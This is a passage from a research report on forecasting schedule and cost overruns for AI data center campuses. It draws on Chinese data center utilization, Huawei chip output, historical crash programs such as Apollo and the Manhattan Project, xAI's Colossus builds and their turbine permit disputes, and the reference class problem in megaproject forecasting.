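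A chip shortage, rather than slow construction, may explain why Building 4 took until about May 2026 to start running at full capacity. The building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and a company short of chips would have had little reason to finish the cooling sooner. Late deliveries of cooling equipment would also fit these dates.

Horinger also has little computing power for its size. Cottier and Bye estimate that it runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they match the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

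The estimate has several steps:

1. Analysts used Epoch's usual cooling model to put the capacity of four buildings at 286 megawatts of IT power.
2. They multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone, which gives about 217 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour and the coloured blur that moving fans leave in satellite images, and left out Building 2, which had none.
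4. They inferred the type of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation.

Nobody can see the chips from above, so the last step is the least certain. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's total, so the uncertainty doesn't change the result much.

Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each perform like about 2.5 H100s. If Horinger's 113,000 chips were all of that kind, the site would have about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of Colossus 2's total. Roughly, then, weaker chips account for a factor of about 3.5 in the gap between the two sites, and the smaller number of chips accounts for a factor of about four.

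### Idle data centers

Many of China's data centers are underused. More than 500 AI computing centers were operating by June 2026, and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction, according to *全国500座智算中心* in the Chinese newsletter 赛格大道 (2026). In 2025 customers used only 36.8% of the available chip-hours. A research institute linked to the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30%.

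The official figure is much higher. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that computing facilities nationwide had a utilization rate of 71.4% by the end of June 2026. The two kinds of figure probably measure different things. The Chinese news site Guancha lists five meanings of "utilization", including the share of racks that hold equipment, the load on the chips and the share of capacity that brings in revenue. If 71% of racks held machines and those machines were busy half the time, overall use would be about 36%, so both statistics could be correct.

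Guancha also describes a badly underused center in western China with about 1,000 chips. Less than half of its racks were full, and the installed servers ran at under 30% of their capacity, so overall use was below 15%. But Guancha rejects a widely repeated estimate that 80% of Chinese data centers are idle, because that figure counts ordinary data centers together with AI ones.

Local officials have reasons to keep building anyway. Their superiors judge them on investment, racks and theoretical computing power, as 赛格大道 explains, while AI companies care about reliability and the cost of each answer. Officials can therefore get credit for a finished data center even if it never has a customer. Ansar and colleagues suspected a similar incentive behind the roads that were finished on time, and local governments again bear much of the cost. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s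 hills* (2026) reports high local debt in Guizhou, a poor province that has built many data centers, and cites researchers who see little economic benefit there.

Big AI companies meanwhile can't get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says almost no chips in the company's cloud servers are idle. Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai network executive, told a conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Many small local centers can't provide the big cluster of well-connected chips needed to train a large model, and other centers are in places with cheap power but no customers.

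Announcements are also a poor guide to working capacity in China. Wu (2026), in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*, reports that only 13.6% of AI computing projects in the first three quarters of 2026 were operating, while 71.6% were still in planning or preparation. The projects aren't necessarily late, because most projects in a fast-growing pipeline are new. Ulanqab's reported growth from 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 to 12.5 in June 2026 compares operating capacity with a total that includes planned capacity.

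### Chips are the tighter limit

赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, the main Chinese chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese customers want at least 4.2 million, a shortfall of nearly 40%. Huawei's 43% share of SMIC's advanced capacity would be about 1.1 million chips, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.07 million new Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in total, including older models.

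Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result a year earlier in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than about 4% of Nvidia's, even on aggressive assumptions. McGuire wants to keep American export controls and has an interest in showing that they work, but Epoch AI's later, more detailed model supports the conclusion. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since both rely on Huawei's published plans.

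McGuire also blames the chip shortage for low Chinese spending. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. Alibaba's full servers make weaker demand a less likely explanation for the gap.

Chinese companies have partly escaped the shortage by renting chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. Their engineers write code in China and run it on Nvidia chips in other countries, which American export rules long allowed. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The effect will depend on how many licences the government grants. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The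 Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

### Using the Chinese record in a forecast

The Chinese record is a reason to slightly adjust the schedule forecast for an American campus, but not the budget forecast. A campus planned to take 24 months would take about 31 with the 28% average schedule overrun of the Department for Transport's railways, and about 25 with the 6% average of the Chinese roads and railways. Even a forecaster who expected the campus to keep to schedule as well as the Chinese projects did would therefore predict an opening only five or six months earlier.

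Most American owners shouldn't get all of that reduction. They can copy the repeated designs and steady crews, and some already do, but Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene still took longer than the first two. They also lack the Chinese state's power over land and permits. Project Jupiter, for example, is stuck because its gas pipeline doesn't have permission to cross public land. A larger reduction makes sense for a campus that already has its power and is repeating a building its crew has just finished.

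In China, faster construction would currently add little AI computing, because chips are scarcer than buildings. That could change, since the Trump administration announced plans in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Many of the idle buildings couldn't house such chips without major work. Modern AI servers pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as average servers, and one zone of nearly identical buildings at Horinger has so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye doubt it holds powerful AI chips. If enough chips arrived, China would need to build or rebuild data centers quickly, and its builders' speed would matter much more.

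## Can urgency and money prevent delay?

Urgency and money can make a project far shorter than normal, but they do less to keep it on schedule, because people in a hurry also set earlier deadlines. They usually raise the cost too. Chinese roads and railways mostly finished close to schedule but over budget. Much the same was true of the famous Western crash programs, which put the completion date above cost, usually in war or emergency. AI companies have good financial reasons to accept higher costs in exchange for speed.

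### Crash programs that met their dates

The table gives costs in the money of the day.

| Program | Target | Result | Early cost estimate | Later or final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Bombs likely in the first half of 1945 | First test in July 1945 | About $0.5 billion | About $2 billion |
| Apollo | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | July 1969 | $10 billion, then $20 billion | $25.8 billion |
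| American merchant ships, 1942–43 | 16 million tons | About 27 million tons | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Germany's floating gas terminals | First one open by winter 2022–23 | December 2022 | About €3 billion | More than €6 billion |

President Roosevelt gave final approval for the atomic bomb in December 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The first test took place about two and a half years later, within weeks of its target date, but the project cost roughly four times the early estimate.

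The size of Apollo's cost overrun depends on which estimate one uses. The web page *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, citing a biography of NASA's head, James Webb, reports that his staff first projected $10 billion in 1961. Webb told them they were assuming that everything would work every time. They raised the estimate to $13 billion, and he told Congress more than $20 billion. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* puts the final cost at about $25.8 billion, including ground facilities and overhead. That total, which paid for six Moon landings, is 158% above the first projection but only 29% above Webb's figure.

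Webb also added margin to the schedule. NASA's early plans aimed for a landing in 1967, but he preferred that President Kennedy promise one only by the end of the decade. The landing came about two years after NASA's internal target, partly because a fire in January 1967 killed three astronauts and halted crewed flights for well over a year.

American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships from welded sections to a single design. The first took about 240 days to build, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks. The yards delivered far more merchant shipping than Roosevelt had asked for in January 1942, much of it Liberty ships. This was partly because they were repeating one design thousands of times, and not only because of money. The haste also reduced quality, and some hulls cracked and a few broke in two.

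Germany's first floating terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened in December 2022, less than ten months after the chancellor announced it in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The terminal is a ship that turns liquefied gas back into ordinary gas, so builders only had to provide a jetty and a pipeline. The energy company Uniper had planned a terminal at the same port a few years earlier. The costs in the table cover several terminals and years of running them.

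### How they bought time

These programs used five main methods, and AI developers use versions of all of them.

| Method | Crash program | AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue several designs at once | The Manhattan Project enriched uranium in three ways and also made plutonium | Arrange turbines, batteries and a grid connection together |
| Order before approval | Germany chartered gas ships before the terminals had their permits | Buy transformers before the site is final |
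| Overlap design and construction | Work on a uranium plant began before anyone had a working filter for it | Start the building before the chip design is final |
| Suspend rules | A German law let officials skip environmental assessments | Mississippi let turbines run for a year without air permits |
| Let the cost rise | The Manhattan Project's cost quadrupled | Pay extra for scarce equipment |

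Most of these methods involve paying for things that may prove useless, but occasionally the spare capacity saves the project. At Hanford, where the Manhattan Project made plutonium, engineers built the first big reactor with about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had requested. When an unexpected by-product suppressed the reaction in 1944, the extra channels let them bring the reactor to full power without rebuilding it. The corresponding risk for AI campuses appeared at Denton, where a change in Nvidia's systems forced Core Scientific to redesign equipment.

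Ordering equipment early is probably the cheapest way to prevent delay. McKinsey's *The capex crucible* says that generators, transformers and switchgear can take 12 to 24 months or longer to arrive, so an owner who orders them a year before the investment decision could save up to a year. If the project is cancelled, the owner can probably resell scarce equipment.

More money does shorten projects, but the time saved is often expensive. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis, the current American Moon program, should cost about $105 billion by its first landing, which NASA plans for 2028. Apollo cost nearly three times as much and took eight years, about a quarter less than the 11 years Artemis will take if it keeps to that date. The comparison is rough, because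 Artemis builds on decades of experience and has different goals.

### Steps that money can't shorten

Some steps take the same time whatever the owner pays. If spending makes the other steps faster:

- new duration = fixed months + (other months ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a 24-month project includes 10 months of steps that can't be sped up. If the owner doubles the speed of everything else, the project takes 17 months. Even with unlimited money, it takes at least 10 months.

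Several steps at an AI campus are hard to shorten. Engineers have to test power and cooling equipment under load, and faults only show up when the machines run. Courts and regulators set their own timetables, and new crews need practice. A rich buyer can outbid someone else to get a transformer sooner, but the factory still needs time to build it.

Better management saves only a modest amount of time on an ordinary project. McKinsey describes a data center operator that used software to reorder the tasks at a 20-megawatt site and built it about 10% faster. McKinsey estimates that the whole industry could cut build times by 10 to 15%, or about three months on a two-year build. Developers who save much more time usually skip a step, for example by using an existing building.

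### Synthetic fuels, a program that failed

Famous crash programs are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. The Congressional Research Service's 2008 report lists bills with titles such as the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence and the New Apollo Energy Act, but none named after the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which failed.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the second oil shock, to fund plants that turn coal and shale into gas and oil. *The Death of Synfuels*, published in Resources, describes a program with a deadline, priority and an allotment of $88 billion, of which slightly less than $20 billion was available immediately. The law required 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Nobody had ever built a plant that produced 50,000 barrels a day, and meeting the first target would have required ten of them,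 at $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion each.

At the start of 1983, only two major plants were under construction, and both predated the corporation. Resources gives their combined planned output as 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the 1987 target. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

One of the two, the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, was built successfully. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, found that it had progressed well and met its production criteria. It was designed to make 137.5 million cubic feet of gas a day, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that it was making 148 million. But energy prices had fallen, and its sponsors defaulted on a $1.54 billion loan that the government had guaranteed. The other plant, which Unocal built in Colorado to make oil from shale,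 was still not performing in 1986 because of technical faults.

Builders never received most of the $88 billion. The corporation mainly offered price guarantees, which paid out only once a plant was producing. Companies dropped their projects when oil prices weakened in 1982. Congress cut the corporation's funds by nearly half in 1984 and closed it in 1986.

The failure had two causes. The target was unrealistic for an untested technology, and the reason for hurrying disappeared. AI developers are much less exposed to the first problem, since they already know how to build data centers, but the second is a real risk for them. A crash program needs its urgency to last until the work is finished, and Intel's fab in Ohio shows how quickly an owner can slow construction when customers don't appear.

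### What a year is worth

The best public estimate of the value of speed comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It models a 100-megawatt American data center over 12 years, plus its value at the end. In this model, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, about 5.5% of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs less, at $441 million.

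A year's delay costs less than a year's revenue because it only postpones most of the revenue and expenses. In the model, revenue is nearly $200 million a month once the data center reaches full capacity, or more than $2 billion a year. The model discounts future money by 6% a year after inflation, so pushing everything back a year reduces the project's present value by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.06, or 5.7%, which is almost exactly the loss the model calculates.

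The $543 million can be used to calculate the largest premium worth paying for speed. Construction of a 100-megawatt site costs about $1.2 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt.

| Delay avoided | Value to the owner | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | 15% |
| 6 months | $353 million | 29% |
| 12 months | $543 million | 45% |
| 18 months | $877 million | 73% |

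An owner who opens on time after a 40% construction overrun, the average for rail in Flyvbjerg's data, thus does slightly better than one who opens a year late and on budget. Turbines are an even clearer case. Doubling their cost takes $168 million off the value of a site that uses them until the grid arrives, so the owner could pay about four times the normal price to open a year sooner. (The values don't rise smoothly because the model discounts cash flows by calendar year.)

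These figures are rough, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge, and a delay may well cost more. The calculation is for an owner that uses its own cash and buys the chips only when the building is ready. If the chips have already arrived, a year in a warehouse uses up a quarter of their assumed four-year life. At Epoch AI's $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, that would waste about $650 million more. The calculation also leaves out any advantage from training a better AI model before a competitor does.

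But demand matters more than speed. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the data center's value by about 8.5%. If a shortfall of the same size lowers the value by a similar amount, an owner who overestimates revenue by 5% loses more than one who opens a year late.

### Colossus and the 122 days

The most famous example of commercial urgency is Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In September 2024, Musk announced that its 100,000 chips were online and that the work had taken 122 days from start to finish (Fortune, 2024).

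Outside evidence mostly supports the claim. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024, which is 131 days before the announcement. Later company figures are harder to match with Epoch's dates:

| Milestone | Company's count | Count from Epoch AI's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | 122 days | 131 days |
| Colossus, from 100,000 to 200,000 chips | About 92 days | 168 days |
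| Colossus 2, first group of chips | 91 days | Up to 233 days |

The 92-day figure comes from Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* and the 91-day figure from SpaceX's 2026 IPO prospectus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the land clearing to 28 February, and Epoch AI thinks the first chips there were running by 19 October 2025. Ninety-one days before that is 20 July, and Musk had shown some racks in place that month, so the company may have started counting when it began installing chips rather than when it cleared the land.

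The 122 days also leave out the two slowest parts of a normal project. xAI moved into an empty Electrolux factory instead of putting up a building, and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. In its prospectus, SpaceX compares its times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. But a factory conversion should be compared with other conversions, such as Denton's, which took 20 months to reach full capacity.

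Grid power arrived in stages after the opening. Satellite images show a second substation almost connected in March 2025 and a third connected by February 2026. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter by infrastructureresearch, reports that xAI paid $24 million for each of two substations and built them itself, which cut the utility's usual 12 to 18 months to 97 days. If the figures are right, this was a bargain, because in Carnegie's model a year saved on 100 megawatts is worth more than 20 times that price.

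Colossus 2 followed the same plan on a larger scale. xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and later a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted enough cooling for 200 megawatts after six months, compared with about 15 months at the Abilene campus. That comparison slightly overstates xAI's lead, since cooling equipment can be in place before any chips run. By Epoch's dates, Colossus 2 went from land clearing to first operation in about eight months, half the 16 months Abilene took, partly because xAI started with an existing building.

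### The permit disputes

The turbines were the fastest source of power and the most contested. In May 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the first Colossus site, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway* reports that the county issued a permit for 15 turbines that July, ten months after Colossus opened. Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat Colossus as unrepresentative partly because xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits.

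Mississippi regulators told xAI in July 2025 that its Southaven turbines needed no permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, when it counted at least 27 turbines and said they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the site had 69 temporary turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Residents described a constant drone that kept children awake.

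On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines don't count as mobile and that the state's opinion doesn't bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Germany's parliament had changed the law before its terminal opened, whereas xAI relied on a state agency's reading of existing law, so xAI's shortcut was much easier to challenge.

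The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day. A day of delay would cost about $14 million, based on Carnegie's estimate scaled up to the 946 megawatts of computing equipment at Colossus 2. So even that maximum fine might have cost less than waiting. The larger threat to the company is an order to install pollution controls or switch turbines off. These figures don't include the cost to people who live next to the plant.

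### When every company is in a hurry

The methods work less well when many companies use them at once. During World War II, the American government gave the Manhattan Project first claim on scarce materials, and less urgent projects had to wait. No one ranks AI developers in this way, so they bid against each other.

Suppose ten developers each need a set of turbines this year and manufacturers can supply only five sets. If opening a year sooner is worth $543 million to each developer, they could bid up the price of a set by nearly that much, which would give the manufacturers most of the gain from opening early. Five developers would still go without. High prices should eventually lead the manufacturers to expand their factories, but that takes years.

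xAI's own speed depended on getting equipment before others did. Ontiveros and colleagues found that it accounted for 67% of the orders at Solaris, a company that rents out turbines, or about 1,140 of 1,700 megawatts. A competitor that wanted to copy Colossus 2 the next month would have found most of that fleet taken.

Haste can still add to total capacity when it puts idle assets to use. The Electrolux factory, the Memphis warehouse and the Southaven power plant weren't being used for AI, and converting them took nothing from another campus. But the supply of large empty buildings near spare power is limited, so the whole industry can't rely on such conversions for long.

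### Faster but still late

Colossus 2 is among the fastest large campuses ever built, but it has still missed its owner's dates. On 17 January 2026, Musk called it the first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 gigawatts in April, in a post quoted by 3DTested. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 megawatts of IT power in January and 946 in June. With cooling and other overheads, the June figure would be between 1.1 and 1.4 gigawatts, so the site missed the April target whether Musk meant IT power or total power. Epoch expects the site to reach 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in February 2027. If Musk meant IT power, that forecast implies that a 14-month plan will have taken 24 months, an overrun of about 70%.

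Nearly every AI developer is in a hurry, but most of the campuses with known target dates were still late. This is good evidence that commercial urgency shortens projects without making them finish on time. The older crash programs look better partly because of selection bias and partly because some of their public dates included slack, which an AI company doesn't have if it tells investors the earliest possible date.

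The evidence on cost is weaker. Costs rose sharply in the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Germany's terminals, but xAI reported a low cost for Colossus 2. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* says that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the first two stages at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure can't include the chips and may leave out the rented turbines, and xAI used an existing warehouse, which is cheaper than a new building. xAI also published no budget, so we can't tell whether the project overran. Crusoe's gas-powered campuses, including Abilene, cost far more per megawatt. Urgency probably raises the cost of a given design, though a developer can offset some of the increase by choosing a simpler one.

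A forecaster should therefore expect a developer with an existing building and its own power to need less time, but still to overrun its schedule. If such a developer plans to open in 12 months and overruns by 43%, as Denton did, it opens after about 17 months. That is five months late, but seven months ahead of a competitor that planned for 24 months and finished on time.

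## Which past projects does an AI campus most resemble?

To predict how late an AI campus will be, a forecaster has to choose which finished projects to compare it with. A campus is a group of buildings that exists to run computers. It may also include a power plant, and its builder may have finished several similar campuses before. Each of these features puts it in a different reference class. No single class fits a whole campus well, so the best forecast probably comes from splitting the campus into parts and using a separate class for each.

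### One plan, several forecasts

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. As Hájek describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, an event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. More data doesn't remove the problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) explains that a finite data set gives only averages over groups and in general can't single out one correct group. The forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* warns that people can almost always find a class that gives the answer they want.

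Suppose an owner commits to a one-gigawatt campus and plans to reach full capacity in 24 months. The table applies five records from earlier in this report to that plan.

| Reference class | Schedule overrun | Full capacity after |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings (median) | 5% | 25 months |
| Railways (median) | 20% | 29 months |
| Large public IT projects (mean) | 24% | 30 months |
| Earlier AI campuses (Abilene to Denton) | 21% to 43% | 29 to 34 months |
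| Nuclear plants (mean) | 64% | 39 months |

The forecasts differ by up to 14 months, more than half the length of the plan. Some of that gap comes from comparing means with medians, and the campus figures run from the start of construction instead of the investment decision.

The choice of class matters less to an owner who wants to be 80% sure of meeting a promised date. The 80th percentile is 40 months for buildings and 39 for railways, although their medians are nearly four months apart. Most buildings finish close to schedule, but the late ones overrun as badly as late railways do.

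Even among buildings, the expected delay depends heavily on the type. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives British officials percentages to add to a project's planned duration when they have no better evidence. It recommends starting from 4% for a standard building, such as an office or an airport terminal, and 39% for a non-standard one, which would extend the 24-month plan to about 25 or 33 months. A building is non-standard if it is innovative or very complex, or if most of its characteristics are unique, and the examples include "high technology facilities". A data hall might count as non-standard when a company first builds it but as standard by the tenth time.

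The Treasury's percentages come from a study the engineering firm Mott MacDonald published in 2002, long before anyone built an AI campus. They are averages measured from the outline business case, which comes before the final investment decision, so they are probably somewhat too high for a project whose owner has already committed the money.

Lenders face the same problem when they assess data center debt. S&P Global uses its corporate criteria when a data center operator issues the debt itself. It can use its project finance criteria when the borrower is a company set up for one project, especially if construction risk remains. S&P could therefore assess the same data halls differently depending on who borrows.

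### The case for the megaproject class

Catherine Hunt Ryan, who runs the manufacturing and technology business of the construction company Bechtel, argued in an April 2026 talk at Duke University that AI infrastructure is a system and no longer just a building. *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026) reports her figures for a gigawatt of AI computing, which are about $15 billion for engineering, equipment and construction, plus $35 billion for chips. Dedicated power generation adds more than $2 billion. The site may need more than 5,000 skilled workers at peak construction.

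Hunt Ryan also pointed out that the shell may stand for 30 or 40 years while its owner replaces the computers every four to six, so an early decision about cooling or electrical load can cause trouble years later. Bechtel sells engineering for complex projects and so has an interest in this view, but others agree. ThinkSet's *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026) compares the largest data centers to infrastructure, partly because the electrical systems can rival the rest of the structure in cost and complexity. It adds that chips can change during construction, which forces builders to revise their orders and the sequence of work.

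Power is the part of an AI campus that most resembles a traditional megaproject. According to PwC, long-lead electrical equipment now takes about three years to arrive, so a two-year plan only works if the owner ordered the equipment at least a year before committing to build. PwC also finds that no single party is responsible for the points where the grid, the equipment and the construction work meet.

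On-site power can be even less settled. Knuhtsen and colleagues found in the filings that the application for one of Project Jupiter's two gas plants listed 34 turbines of two makes, with the mix depending on what the developers could buy. A builder can't finish the plant's foundations, piping and controls without knowing which turbines will arrive.

Inexperience makes this worse. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe APR Energy, which announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas in June 2025, with a first phase planned for early 2026. The company was still looking for a data center developer and a customer. They say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center.

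Flyvbjerg thinks megaprojects go wrong more often because of a bad start than because of later mistakes. He told Jakobsen and Mortensen (2026), in *For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter*, that people decide too quickly, and that even skilled builders can't deliver a project whose business case was bad from the start. An AI developer that announces a date before it has a gas supply fits this description well.

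Insurers also struggle to fully cover campuses of this size. ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured* reports that a single site can be worth $10 billion to $30 billion and that a third to a half of project values fall outside traditional insurance. This is weak evidence about delay, because a campus can be too valuable to insure fully even if its builder is reliable.

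### The case against

Much of a campus is the same hall built repeatedly, and factories now make many of the parts. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that this modular approach cuts construction time by about 36%, or seven to nine months, and cost by about 8%. Each building in Abilene used roughly 672 factory-made wall panels. Crews put up 15 to 20 a day, which helped them make each shell weatherproof in under eight weeks.

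Flyvbjerg's favourite comparison is between a nuclear plant, which is one large custom design, and a solar farm, which consists of small identical panels. The solar farm does far better on budget and schedule. He calls generative AI a huge megaproject, but he recommends building its data centers as modules and repeating the same or nearly the same project hundreds of times.

Repetition only helps if builders have time to learn from it. Flyvbjerg advised Denmark's regional governments to build one of their planned "super hospitals" first and use the lessons for the next, but they didn't follow this advice. AI developers are in a similar hurry. In Abilene, Crusoe started Buildings 3 and 4 about six months before it announced that the first two were running, so it couldn't have used lessons from testing the first two when it set the schedule.

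Factory work also doesn't speed up some of the slowest steps. Bontigui and colleagues say that builders can't move site preparation and foundations into a factory, and that Meta's tents speed up the enclosure but not the grid connection, power, cooling or testing. The 36% saving is also in duration, not in overrun. If a developer uses factory-made parts to promise an earlier date, the campus can still miss that date by just as much.

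Large size may not be a disadvantage either. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that large campuses took no longer to build than smaller sites. The median build was five months shorter than SynMax's older data implied. But the projects averaged 65 megawatts each, for a total of nine gigawatts, so they reveal little about gigawatt campuses. Hyperscale projects made up 94% of the sample, which leaves only about eight others for comparison. SynMax also excluded extreme delays from its medians, although a megaproject forecast is meant to account for them.

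A campus can also open one building at a time, whereas a railway tunnel earns nothing until it is complete. New Carlisle was running its first buildings nine months before it reached a gigawatt. Even if the last building is a year late, most of the computing power may be available on time.

Private owners have a strong reason to finish quickly. Hunt Ryan estimated that a one-gigawatt campus earns $29 million a day, and called that conservative. Carnegie's model of a smaller site implies more than twice as much per gigawatt. Flyvbjerg agrees that private decision-makers have more of their own money at stake than politicians do. But the evidence that this makes them finish on schedule is poor, since companies in a hurry also promise earlier dates.

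The case for rejecting a reference class is strongest for IT, because the extreme overruns in Flyvbjerg's IT data come mostly from software systems. Chips arrive as finished products, and crews at Denton installed them quickly once the building was ready. Installation can go wrong, but it is more like fitting out a factory than writing a new payroll system, so the IT class should have little influence on a campus forecast.

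### Is "AI is different" an example of uniqueness bias?

Project leaders often say that their project can't be compared with any other. Flyvbjerg uses the term "uniqueness bias" for the tendency to see a project as more singular than it is. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested whether this bias is associated with poor results. They contacted 365 organisations, 34 of which shared records of finished IT projects. They then interviewed the leaders of 219 recent projects, with budgets from $77,000 to $4.5 billion.

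*The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) reports how project leaders rated, from 1 to 10, their agreement that their project was unique and so hard to compare with others. It says 28% gave a rating of 7 or more. It then compares the 59 projects in that group with 6,219 others and identifies an earlier, similar project for every one, in the same organisation or industry. (Fifty-nine is 27% of the 219 projects rated, so one of the figures is slightly off.) One project rated 10 was the installation of standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic, which the company had already installed at nearly 1,000 other sites.

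Projects with higher ratings overran their budgets by more:

| Outcome | Projects with data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | 5 percentage points higher for each extra point on the scale |
| Cost overrun of 76% or more | 167 | 37% risk at a rating of 10, 1% at a rating of 1 |
| Schedule overrun | 108 | No significant link |
| Benefits | 38 | No significant link |

The link with cost is real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points for each step, so the gap between a rating of 1 and a rating of 10 could be from 10 to 78 points. The 37% is also doubtful. It is a prediction from a fitted curve, although the 2025 article presents it as the share of actual projects. The coefficients in the 2024 paper give about 30% instead.

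The study found no link between uniqueness bias and delays, which matters more here because most worries about AI campuses concern dates. Uniqueness bias may still cause delays that a sample of 108 projects was too small to detect, but for now the study supports only a warning about budgets.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. The researchers interviewed leaders after the projects had finished, and someone whose project went badly over budget has good reason to call it unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit in the 2024 paper that they can't statistically rule this out, but the 2025 article calls the bias the cause of the overruns "from a statistical perspective", which is too strong. Difficulty could also explain part of the link, since projects with complex processing and many unknowns in their design got higher uniqueness ratings.

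The study also can't show how an unprecedented project would perform, because it found none. With more than 6,000 candidates and a loose enough standard of similarity, nearly every project will have a precedent. A loose match can still be useful. In the early 2000s, a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg to estimate the cost risk of decommissioning the country's nuclear plants, and he declined because he had no data on decommissioning. The official proposed using the overruns of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, reasoning that decommissioning, a newer and longer job, could hardly be less risky, and Sweden adopted the idea.

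People who say "AI is different" to avoid any comparison show uniqueness bias. Builders have put up large halls, gas plants and substations for decades. Even NASA's leaders objected to calling Apollo exceptional, because earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic technology. The claim is reasonable when it leads to a better reference class. For example, others can check the argument that a campus should be compared with wind farms instead of nuclear plants because its halls are identical. Optimists can show uniqueness bias by assuming that rich owners will never be late, and pessimists by assuming that nobody has built anything like this before.

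### Forecasting a campus in parts

*The Uniqueness Trap* recommends breaking an unfamiliar project into modules that have precedents. The Treasury similarly tells officials to treat a mixed project as a programme of several projects. An AI campus divides naturally into data halls, power and chips. A forecaster can compare the halls with other buildings of a repeated design, the power with past power plants or grid connections, and the chips with the supplier's past deliveries.

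The parts then have to be combined correctly. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being ready on time, and the three are independent:

- chance that all three are on time = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%

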